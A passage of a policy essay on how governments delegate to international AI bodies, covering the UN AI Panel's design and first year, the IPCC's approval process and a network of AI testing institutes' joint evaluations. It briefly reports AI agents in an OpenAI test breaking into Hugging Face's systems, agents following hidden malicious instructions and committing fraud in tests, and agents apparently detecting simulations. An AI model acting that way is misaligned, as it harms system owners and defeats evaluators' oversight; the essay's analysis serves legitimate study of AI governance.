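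*The competence-control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies* (Rittberger, Ruffing and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments have more options than this dilemma suggests, because an agency can be independent in two ways and a government can grant one while limiting the other. The first concerns the agency's people, such as who selects and removes its leaders and who sits on its board. The second concerns its work, such as whether it sets its own priorities, hires its own staff and makes decisions that others can't overrule.

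They scored the founding laws of all 38 EU agencies on both kinds of independence, using 24 items. The average was 0.52 out of 1 for each kind, but the mix varied between agencies. The European Medicines Agency and the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre, for example, have the same overall independence. The medicines agency has wide freedom over its procedures and priorities, but its staff are under fairly tight control. The cybersecurity centre's staff are more independent, but they have less freedom to decide what the centre does.

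Agencies that help write general regulations scored highest on both kinds. Rittberger and colleagues had expected this, because the costs of a general rule are spread over many companies and countries. When an agency decides on a single product, the cost may fall on one company, whose government will probably complain, so they expected governments to keep tighter control over the people who make such decisions.

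The choice of experts can matter as much as the choice of leaders. The European Food Safety Authority picks its own network of academic experts, while the European Medicines Agency relies on experts whom national authorities nominate. The food agency's advice on genetically modified products often conflicts with what the Commission and national authorities want.

Separating the two kinds of independence makes the dilemma easier to manage but doesn't remove it. The medicines agency can act effectively, but it depends on national authorities for expertise it might otherwise have developed itself. The scores also come from legal texts, and Rittberger and colleagues did not test whether agencies with more independent staff become more competent. Lall found that formal independence was a poor guide to practice in international organisations, which is a reason to be careful about assuming that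 independent staff make an agency more competent.

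## Scientific panels on AI: advice without authority

A scientific panel, like an agency, can be independent in who its members are, in what they write, or in both. Governments can choose the authors and then not interfere with their work, or they can let scientists write freely and then review every sentence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the International AI Safety Report and the UN AI Panel combine these controls differently, but none of them can order a government to do anything.

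| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the authors | A bureau that governments elect, from names that governments and other organisations put forward | The chair, whom the UK government appointed | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who sets the questions | Governments, who agree the outline | The chair and writers, with advice from national nominees | The Panel, within its mandate |
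| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The chair and writers | The Panel |
| Who pays | Mostly governments, through a trust fund | Mostly the UK government | Voluntary donors, plus support from existing UN resources |
| Who runs the secretariat | The World Meteorological Organization hosts it | The UK's AI Security Institute | The UN's technology office, with staff from two UN agencies |

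### How governments approve a climate summary

Governments help define the IPCC's questions and review its drafts, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. One cycle of reports takes six to seven years, according to Tony Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Governments accept the full report, which runs to thousands of pages, without editing it. They approve only the summary for policymakers line by line. It is a few dozen pages long and probably the only part that most ministries read.

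At the approval session, which usually lasts about a week, the chair puts the text on a screen one sentence at a time, and any government can object. The lead authors are in the room and can reject wording that their chapters don't support. If an objection persists, a smaller group meets separately to look for a compromise. The sentence passes once no government objects, and it is deleted if nobody can find acceptable wording.

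When every party must approve each line of a summary, it is much easier to remove a true sentence than to add a false one. Suppose the twelve owners of a block of flats have to agree on every line of a surveyor's summary, and one of them, who is about to sell, objects to the line about damp in her wall. The surveyor won't write that the wall is dry, but he may agree to leave the line out.

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve a summary on ways of limiting emissions. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, described the session in an open letter to the scientists in charge. Delegates removed almost 75% of the text in his section, including nearly all the explanations and examples under the headings, and he suggested calling the result the "Summary by Policymakers". Sometimes one or two countries were enough to get a sentence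 removed. Many delegates also negotiated in the UN climate talks, so they had a stake in how the summary described those talks.

He wasn't a neutral witness, since he was complaining about cuts to his own work, and the full chapter kept the material governments had removed from the summary. But his account fits the rule well, because a single determined government can hold up everyone else. Authors can at least see the cuts made in the session. If they expect a fight and leave a sentence out of the draft, governments may never learn that it was missing.

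A government should find it harder to dismiss a summary that its own delegates approved, but this effect has limits. American delegates took part in the IPCC's approval sessions for decades, and the United States still included the IPCC in its list of withdrawals in January 2026.

### The International AI Safety Report

The UK government gave other governments much less control over the International AI Safety Report. It announced the report at its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it, according to the government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025.

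Other governments take part through an advisory panel. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures* gave the panel 31 national nominees and one from the UN, who advise the chair on content and comment on drafts. They were to meet at least twice while each report was being prepared. Nominees can object to a sentence but, unlike IPCC delegates, cannot veto it.

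The arrangement produced an interim report about six months after the summit, roughly a twelfth of the length of an IPCC cycle. It also concentrates control in the UK government, which chose the chair, provides the secretariat and kept the copyright in the first versions. Most developing countries had no nominee and little reason to treat the report as theirs, even if the UK never uses its position to influence the findings.

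### Resolution 79/325 as a contract

Every UN member state has a small part in the UN AI Panel. The UN General Assembly is the collective principal, the panel's 40 members are its agent, and resolution 79/325 is the contract between them. The resolution sets out in fair detail who does the work but gives almost no instructions on how to do it.

The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve. The first call drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany.

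The panel's annual report must synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and its members decide which thematic briefs are needed. They present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting that the same resolution created. Up to twice a year, the co-chairs also update the General Assembly and hear its views.

This is the strongest right states have while the work is going on. The resolution gives them no vote on the text and no procedure for dismissing a member. Members serve in a personal capacity, so a government has no formal authority to instruct a scientist from its own country. In these respects the Panel looks more like a trustee than an ordinary agent, although it has nothing to enforce.

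Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and must keep disclosing them if the Assembly appoints them. But the resolution doesn't specify who examines the disclosures, whether the public may read them or what happens if a conflict is serious. It also doesn't specify how members should draft a report, settle a disagreement or get their work reviewed.

Oweke, who took part in the negotiations, attributes these gaps to political expediency. Developing countries wanted a light link through which governments could give administrative guidance, but richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on fuller principles, so they adopted a vague text. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states sets the rules and a bureau administers them, whereas at the UN AI Panel the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to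 do both.

States kept more control over the Panel's resources and its future. The Secretary-General must find staff support within existing resources. Governments, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, which must be public. During its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether the Panel's terms of reference should continue. The Panel doesn't close automatically if the Assembly makes no decision, but its members' terms end on 11 February 2029, and it can't continue for long after that unless states appoint new members.

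### The vote on the members

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025. When the Assembly considered the list of members on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly voted 117 to two in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records no explanation from Paraguay.

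The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She said the United States would "not cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and objected to the "nontransparent" choice of members, according to the Inquirer.

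The complaint about authority fits an AI regulator better than it fits this Panel, which can't make rules. The Panel's advice can still matter to a country that hosts leading AI companies, because other governments may regulate those companies based on it. The complaint about transparency is more specific. Guterres said that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies had reviewed the candidates. A government can't tell from the published call and criteria why one applicant got a place and another didn't.

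Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian expert, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. It could not vote against him alone because the Assembly voted on the whole list. States therefore had only weak control over selection, since they had to accept or reject all 40 of the Secretary-General's names together, and rejecting them would have delayed a report due in July.

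Other governments tried to influence the Panel by making requests. The UK urged members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. China asked them to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure) as a core issue.

### The Panel's first year

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The members met in person in Madrid in April, and the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June. The automatic transcript of that briefing, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), is the best account of how the Panel worked.

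Members chose among seven working groups, on subjects from the economy to child safety. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule but had no extra say over content. Any member could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings. A smaller editorial group, also open to all members, handled urgent decisions. Most members had two or three meetings a week on top of their ordinary jobs.

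On 1 July the Panel published a preliminary report, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It warned above all that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

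The resolution required an annual report, and the first was due in July, according to the FAQ. Bengio told the Assembly that the first full report would appear in 2027. The Panel delivered less than its mandate called for, but that doesn't necessarily mean it was shirking. States had appointed its members less than five months before the deadline, and their working schedule doesn't suggest minimal effort.

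The need for agreement probably affected the content more than the deadline did. Ressa told governments that 40 scientists who must agree tend toward central positions, and that governments should treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Suppose four members put the chance of some harm at 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. All four can honestly sign a statement that the chance is at least 5%, but a minister who reads it can't tell that one of them puts the chance at 40%.

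The IPCC loses information when governments remove sentences, but a panel that works by consensus can lose it even without government involvement. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the text as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. This has an advantage over the IPCC's rule because the majority can publish a finding despite one member's doubts, but readers don't learn which findings were doubted.

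The Panel issued its first thematic brief on 21 September and its second shortly before 23 November, when Barbados and the UN hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Panel members were among the roughly 150 expected participants, along with ministers, company leaders and heads of AI safety institutes, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The organisers planned no negotiated outcome. At the summit, Guterres asked member states for a framework to manage AI risks by 2027, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

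The second brief, on capacity-building, argued that countries can benefit from existing systems, adapting openly available models or building narrower ones of their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). Data and its governance had the highest value for reuse but attracted the least investment. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from a UN innovation network, adds that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little data.

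China had asked for work on this subject in February, and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, had stressed it in June. The European Union had suggested nine other topics for briefs, including cybersecurity, education and the labour market. The Panel may have been listening to the states that need its advice most, or its members may have chosen the subject for their own reasons. One brief can't show which, but it suggests that states without a vote on the text can still get a subject onto the agenda.

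### Testing the September brief for mission creep

The September brief is the harder case, because it examined a recent incident at a named company. During an OpenAI test between May and July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The brief defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It concludes that stopping this incident doesn't guarantee that people can control AI agents, particularly as the agents become more capable.

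The subject is well within the mandate because the resolution covers the risks of AI, a company's test belongs to the non-military domain, and the members decide which briefs are necessary. Read strictly, the resolution's mention of one annual report "including thematic briefs" might mean chapters instead of separate publications. But the European Union told the Panel in June that the text allowed briefs as needed, and it welcomed them as a way to keep up with AI between annual reports.

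It is less obvious that examining an incident counts as "synthesizing and analysing existing research". It does if the members relied on published accounts and compared them with earlier studies. Interviewing engineers or going through a company's logs would have been accident investigation instead. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief, mentions no interviews or logs and describes the brief as setting the findings from the incident against wider research.

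The Panel came closest to exceeding its mandate on the requirement to be non-prescriptive. The press release quotes one member, Qinghua Lu, as saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) treated the brief as a call for action. Lu's statement doesn't tell any government which law to pass, however, and a scientist who reports that a safeguard fails will nearly always seem to recommend a better one. The brief also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. That phrase is bolder, because at the UN it usually refers to the work of the Security Council.

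The Assembly gave the Panel wide freedom over subjects but almost no powers, so on this evidence the brief isn't mission creep. The Panel's tasks would clearly exceed its mandate only if it did something other than write. A stronger objection is to the brief's quality. The Panel released it as an advance unedited version while world leaders were in New York, and Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Governments may not notice this difference when both carry the Panel's name.

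### Industry, donors and the secretariat

Critics who worry that companies or donors could capture the Panel have mostly found channels of influence.

Oweke counts four members, or 10% of the Panel, who work primarily for large US technology firms. He adds that some of these firms face accusations of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research. Four members can't outvote the other 36, but they can argue against a finding for weeks, and a panel that seeks consensus has some reason to give way. In June, the European Union asked what safeguards kept members' employers out of the Panel's internal deliberations and how the Panel managed conflicts of interest in practice.

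A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report included no declarations of members' interests. The report named the donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth) but gave no amounts or conditions. The resolution requires contributions to be public, and naming donors without giving amounts seems to fall short of that. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so she is unlikely to be hostile to the idea.

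Other scientific bodies handle declarations of interest in different ways. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports. The IPCC keeps the forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues prefer full publication and a committee that can require members to withdraw from a discussion. The committee is probably more important, because publishing a form doesn't stop a member from drafting the section on her own employer.

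The secretariat problem is unusual because states apparently tried to prevent it. By Oweke's account, they were unwilling to make the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies the secretariat, because it has its own policy mandate, and wanted to draw on a wider group of UN bodies. The resolution therefore asked the Secretary-General to use capacities from across the UN system. He put the office in charge of coordination and added staff from the ITU and UNESCO. This arrangement complies with the resolution, which doesn't exclude the office, but is contrary to the wish Oweke describes. The same three bodies had reviewed the candidates for the Panel.

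The FAQ describes the secretariat's role as "enabling" and says that it doesn't direct the scientific work. It also says that UN officials don't review or approve the findings. This partly answers Tucker and colleagues, who found it unclear whether states filter the Panel's output as they do at the IPCC. The September press release repeats these assurances but mentions neither published declarations of interest nor a rule on when members must withdraw. The secretariat may also give "substantive support" at the Panel's request, which is more than the administrative help that Oweke says governments had in mind. Busy members with other jobs will be tempted to ask for a lot of this support.

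Tucker and colleagues also object to the Panel's evidence. The report warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it relies heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers and people close to them. The Panel can't easily avoid this, because its job is to synthesise existing research and companies produce much of the research on frontier AI. The Panel could mark which findings depend on a developer's own figures and which outsiders have reproduced. This would take little work and help readers more than another general warning.

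The Panel's output so far doesn't suggest that companies control it. The July report warns about the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries. The September brief points to neglected security practices and questions the way companies train AI agents. A company with real control over the Panel would probably have softened both. But readers can see only what the Panel published, and companies may influence a scientific report mainly by keeping material out of it.

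Influence by experts is a more plausible worry. Tucker and colleagues ask why the report gives so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which match the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members, and less to the everyday harms of existing systems. The report does cover mental health, abuse of children, inequality and minority languages, so the complaint is about proportion. Members may have judged the catastrophic risks more important, but outsiders cannot tell without an account of how they ranked the topics.

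Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN AI Panel and is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. There are good reasons for the overlap. He knows how to produce a large report quickly, and he can keep the two groups from duplicating work. The UN panel's members elected him, and his co-chair comes from a very different field.

When both reports have the same chair, governments lose some of the benefit of having two separate advisers. The Panel's preliminary report cites an update to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led. If both reports warn of the same danger, a minister might treat the warnings as independent even though they rest partly on the same studies and the same person's judgement. A different chair for one of the reports would reduce this problem, though the field is small enough that many of the authors would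 still know each other.

### A council of states above the experts

Before states agreed on the resolution, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested giving governments a formal role in approving the report. It responded to a March 2025 draft that had an expert committee of 20 and an advisory committee of 40 people serving in a personal capacity. The proposal would have replaced those 40 people with 40 states, which the General Assembly would elect for three years.

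This council would approve the experts, any budget and the annual report. The proposal would therefore have given states more influence than the UN AI Panel does. Below the council, an expert committee of 15 to 20 people would write the report, drawing on four working groups. Committee members couldn't be current employees of a government or a company, or earn significant consulting fees from one. Each working group could include up to three experts with ties to industry, and companies would have their own advisory council.

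The experts' draft would be the default text. A state on the council that disagreed with a passage could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the wording would take two-thirds of the council, or 27 of the 40 states. At the IPCC, by contrast, a single government can keep a sentence out of the summary by refusing to accept it.

The proposal's weak point is the final vote, because the report as a whole would also need a two-thirds majority and 14 states could block it. Suppose 14 governments dislike a finding about surveillance. They lack the 27 votes needed to delete it, but they can threaten to reject the whole report a week before the Global Dialogue, and the other 26 may then agree to drop the finding to save the rest. The proposal would protect the experts much better if their text came out on schedule whether or not the council approved it.

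Morse and colleagues expect state support to bring a report more publicity and more influence on policy. They choose voting over consensus because an IPCC-style negotiation would take too long for an annual report. They also cite the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Civil Aviation Organization, where councils of about 35 states oversee technical work. State approval has an obvious purpose in those bodies because they set standards that governments then have to live with, but it is less clear what approval adds to a summary of research.

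A council of 40 states might not have satisfied the United States, the Panel's main opponent. The US objected to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and the council would give such governments seats. Morse and colleagues want the leading AI countries to have seats by custom. That would keep those countries involved, but it would also let the governments with the most at stake vote on what the report says about their own companies. The other 153 UN members would have no vote in the council until their turn came.

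Lall's own finding that independence in practice is associated with better performance is a reason for caution about the proposal. It leaves the drafting to experts, but if they know that 27 governments can rewrite a passage, they may start to write what those governments will accept.

The footnotes seem worth having without the rest. A government that disagreed with a finding could record its objection under its own name, and readers could judge the objection alongside the evidence. In February the United States could object only by voting against all 40 members. Footnotes wouldn't delay the report by much and would leave the findings intact.

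States will soon have a chance to reconsider the Panel's design. The second Global Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must seek agreement among governments on AI governance priorities before the review of the Panel's mandate. The Panel's first full annual report is due at the Dialogue, so its members will be finishing it as governments start to discuss whether the Panel should continue.

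## Joint testing networks: cooperation with little delegation

States have delegated less to the evaluation network than to the UN AI Panel. The network's members are government institutes that compare ways of testing AI models. They are like managers of neighbouring buildings who meet a few times a year to compare how they test their lifts. The managers may learn a lot from one another, but each still works for his own building's owners. Nobody has hired the group, so there would be nobody to dismiss if it stopped meeting.

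### Is the network an agent?

Ten members launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the members signed a mission statement and that more than $11 million went to research on AI-generated content. A mission statement can work as a mandate only if there is a separate body to carry it out, and the network appears to have no staff or budget of its own. Employees of the member institutes write its reports, and its joint tests have run on software from the British and Singaporean institutes.

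The coordinator is the closest thing to an agent. The UK took on this role in December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*, and led the drafting of the network's guidance the following year. Whoever writes the first draft has some influence over the result, so the other members have delegated a little. But the drafters work for the British government, and the other members can refuse to agree to what they write.

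Governments therefore control the work mainly through their own institutes. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST. In February 2026, NIST announced that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as a government delegate would (NIST, 2026). The United States helped lead the first joint test, played a small part in the second and stayed out of the third, then hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025. It needed nobody's permission for any of this. It lacked such fine control over the World Health Organization, where its main ways of acting alone were to withhold money and, eventually, to leave.

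The network has ten principals, each with its own agent, and the agents cooperate. This differs from the two usual arrangements for several principals, collective and multiple, in which the principals share one agent. An institute that neglects the joint work may disappoint the other nine, but it has slacked only if its own government wanted the work done.

### The change of name

The group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* attributes the change of name and mandate to the participating governments. This is plausible because the British and American governments had both dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier that year.

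The agenda also became narrower. The San Francisco meeting covered AI-generated content and risk assessment as well as testing, while the guidance issued after the name change is about testing. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed as an open question whether evaluations should use a "risk model", meaning a theory of how what they measure could lead to real harm.

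The tests changed much less than the network's name and agenda. The first, in 2024, already focused on testing methods and did not aim to produce findings about safety. Most likely, governments chose the name and narrowed the agenda, while their specialists carried on with what they were already doing. This is hard to confirm because the people who represent an institute at these meetings also represent its government.

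American influence is easier to trace. NIST noted that the consensus reached in San Diego reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft guide to automated benchmark tests. The network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul, and the AI Security Institute describes it as building on NIST's guidance. The American draft may have been the best available, so this influence isn't evidence of capture.

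The document is non-binding guidance for third-party evaluators, meaning testers independent of the developer. It covers how to set objectives, choose benchmarks, make results comparable, bring out a model's full ability, and keep records that reveal mistakes.

### Three joint tests

The network had published three joint exercises by October 2026. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found none after July 2025. They used the published reports to work out what each institute had done.

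| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Names withheld |
| Subject | School maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking | Fraud and data leaks by AI agents in nine languages; hacking |
| Leaders, who all ran models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
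| Others who ran models | None named | Australia | Australia, France, South Korea, EU |
| Others with a recorded role, but no record of running models | None named | Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, EU, US | Canada, Japan, Kenya |

In the first exercise, three institutes gave the same model the same school maths problems. Singapore initially scored 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the gap to how the software extracted the model's answers and the limit it set on their length. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

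The gap on the reading test had a different cause. The United States scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3. No team had made a mistake, but the American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its instructions.

This is a clear case of the hidden action problem, because the score depended partly on how hard the testers worked. The problem matters more in tests for dangerous skills, where a team that makes little effort will get a low score and the model will look safer than it is. The best-practice document could help, because others can check testers' effort if the testers record their settings and methods.

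The second exercise tested how two models responded to harmful requests, such as those for help committing crimes or getting around safeguards. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English.

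A third AI model also marked the answers, which would be much cheaper than using people if its marks were reliable. It disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on fewer than 5% in four of the ten languages. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. For example, when a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked about testing its DNA, the model being tested gave practical advice along with some legal cautions. The AI marker passed the answer because of the cautions, but the human marker failed it.

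People also disagreed about what counts as harm, partly because the law varies. Canada's institute found that one request meant to test for copyright violations involved *The Waste Land*, which is out of copyright in Canada. Because the ten institutes answer to different authorities, they will probably never agree on a single set of correct answers to such questions.

The third exercise moved from chatbots to AI agents, which can use tools such as email and web browsers. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each language. Some asked the agent to commit fraud. Others were harmless but had malicious instructions hidden in a file or web page. Pass rates averaged about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. These low pass rates overstate the danger, because a model could also fail by refusing a harmless task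 or being unable to finish it.

Automated judges did worse than before. They disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually too lenient. In a few cases, the AI agent's output suggested that it had detected the simulation. In one of these, the output included a warning to use such simulations responsibly while the agent was creating a false identity. Test results may not predict a model's behaviour elsewhere if the model can detect the test.

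The British, Australian and EU teams also varied the settings on two sets of hacking tasks. Changing the instructions or removing one of the AI agent's tools made no significant difference. One model used up its allowance of text in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder set, but doubling the allowance barely helped. In the first exercise, though, different instructions seem to have moved the reading score by several points. There is no obvious rule for which settings matter, which is a good reason to report all of them.

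### Who does the work

Networks are prone to free riding because members can use a shared test without paying for it. Suppose a testing platform costs £1 million to build and is worth £1.5 million to one large institute and £200,000 to each of the other nine. The large institute will build it alone, and the others will use it for free. Then suppose that adding a language costs £100,000. It is worth £60,000 to the country where people speak it and £10,000 to each of the other nine members, or £150,000 in total. The language is worth adding, but no institute will pay for it alone.

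Singapore and the UK led and ran models in all three joint testing exercises, while six of the network's ten members never led one. The network reduces free riding by assigning institutes particular languages to check and crediting their staff by name. This works less well for languages that no member is responsible for. India, for example, isn't a member, and Hindi and Telugu were among the three languages where the automated judges did worst in the third exercise.

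Kenya's institute translated the tasks into Kiswahili, checked the results, and wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring method. Adan and colleagues argue that this kind of participation doesn't enable an institute to evaluate models independently. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least part of an exercise.

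The reports on the joint tests may leave out some of what participants did, and the division of labour may have been voluntary. Canada has no record of running models either, so national income can't fully explain which countries ran them. Letting one institute run most of the tests also has advantages. After the second exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reported that agreeing on a common format in advance had saved time.

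But errors are harder to find when only one team runs a test in the common format. Singapore's maths score was wrong by about six points, and the teams found out because two others had run the same test separately. If Singapore had run it alone, 89.9% might well have become the official result. Having all ten institutes run every test would be expensive, but having a second institute repeat a random sample would catch many such errors. It would also give Kenya and Canada a reason to build the capacity to run models themselves.

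### What members won't share

The first joint test used school maths problems that were already public and that the best models had almost mastered, so it was easy to share everything. Governments care much more about whether a model can help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, and they have the most reason to keep those results secret.

Some secrecy is sensible. Canada's institute has argued for "selective disclosure", in which testers explain their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous details, such as questions about biological weapons or ways to defeat a model's safeguards. Publishing the questions can also spoil a test, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not.

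Governments also have less public-spirited reasons to withhold test findings. If the American institute finds a serious weakness in an American model, telling nine other governments could help users in those countries protect themselves, but it could also embarrass the company and help foreign intelligence services exploit the weakness. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI in August 2026 but decided not to publish it. If the method is secret, outsiders will struggle to interpret any published results.

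Better guidance won't solve this problem, because the institutes may be following their governments' wishes exactly. Members could still share some information at little risk, for example by revealing that a model had failed a certain type of test without revealing the questions, or by warning one another privately before a model's release. Both depend on trust between governments, which a technical network can do only a little to create.

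### Access on the developer's terms

The first two exercises used models whose weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) anyone could download, so the testers didn't need a developer's permission. Testers usually need permission for the most capable models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

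American testing terms are also fairly weak. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House's framework for testing how well models can hack is voluntary. A developer that dislikes a tester's methods can therefore withhold its next model. Testers know this, so they have a reason to be lenient even if no developer threatens to withhold one.

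Some private evaluators now have much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, would get access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also requires, among other conditions, that evaluators hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

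This goes well beyond testing a finished model for a few days. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since its business is evaluating models and it has taken steps to become an embedded evaluator. But its point about timing seems right.

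However, the company still chose the evaluator and set the terms. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. A private evaluator inside a company isn't the government's agent. The government can't tell the evaluator what to examine, and it may learn only what the evaluator publishes. Public institutes will need either an equally broad invitation from companies or a legal right to enter.

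Even full access may not produce much evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that outside evaluations produce useful results. In the network's first exercise, three institutes had the same unrestricted access to the same model, but the reading scores they recorded for it differed by more than nine points.

Reading comprehension tests have known correct answers, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Developers report scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Companies also rarely make precise safety claims that an outsider could check. Even an evaluator working inside the company with full access might be unable to say how large the risk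 is.

Access is still worth having, because nobody can develop better methods without studying the systems. But a government shouldn't treat an evaluator's presence as a sign that a model is safe. It should ask what the evaluator tested, which results would have counted as a failure, and whether anyone else could repeat the work.

### Steering by support

Even if the network can't give orders, it can influence people who want similar things. *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl, 2015) calls this orchestration. An international body enlists willing intermediaries and supports them with money, information or public approval, and they try to change how a third group behaves. The intermediaries can decline, and the international body can sanction them only by withdrawing its support.

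The managers of the ten buildings might, for example, write a good checklist for independent lift engineers and recommend the engineers who use it. The managers wouldn't have hired the engineers, but lift companies might take the inspections more seriously.

The best-practice document works in roughly this way. The network is the orchestrator, third-party evaluators are the intermediaries, and AI developers are the group the network hopes to influence. So far, the network has supported the evaluators mainly with advice and any prestige that comes from agreement among ten institutes.

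Orchestration works best when the intermediary has some leverage over the group it is meant to influence. In AI, developers mostly have leverage over evaluators, because evaluators need developers to give them access to models. An evaluator that follows the network's guidance and asks for three more weeks with a model may lose the job to one that doesn't ask. Governments could change this by requiring developers to use evaluators that follow that guidance, but that would be regulation rather than orchestration.

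### A small permanent secretariat

A small secretariat could make the network a better orchestrator. It could keep joint tests going when the coordinator changes or loses interest. It could also pay for computing time, so that institutes with less money could run models themselves, and assign a second institute to repeat each important test.

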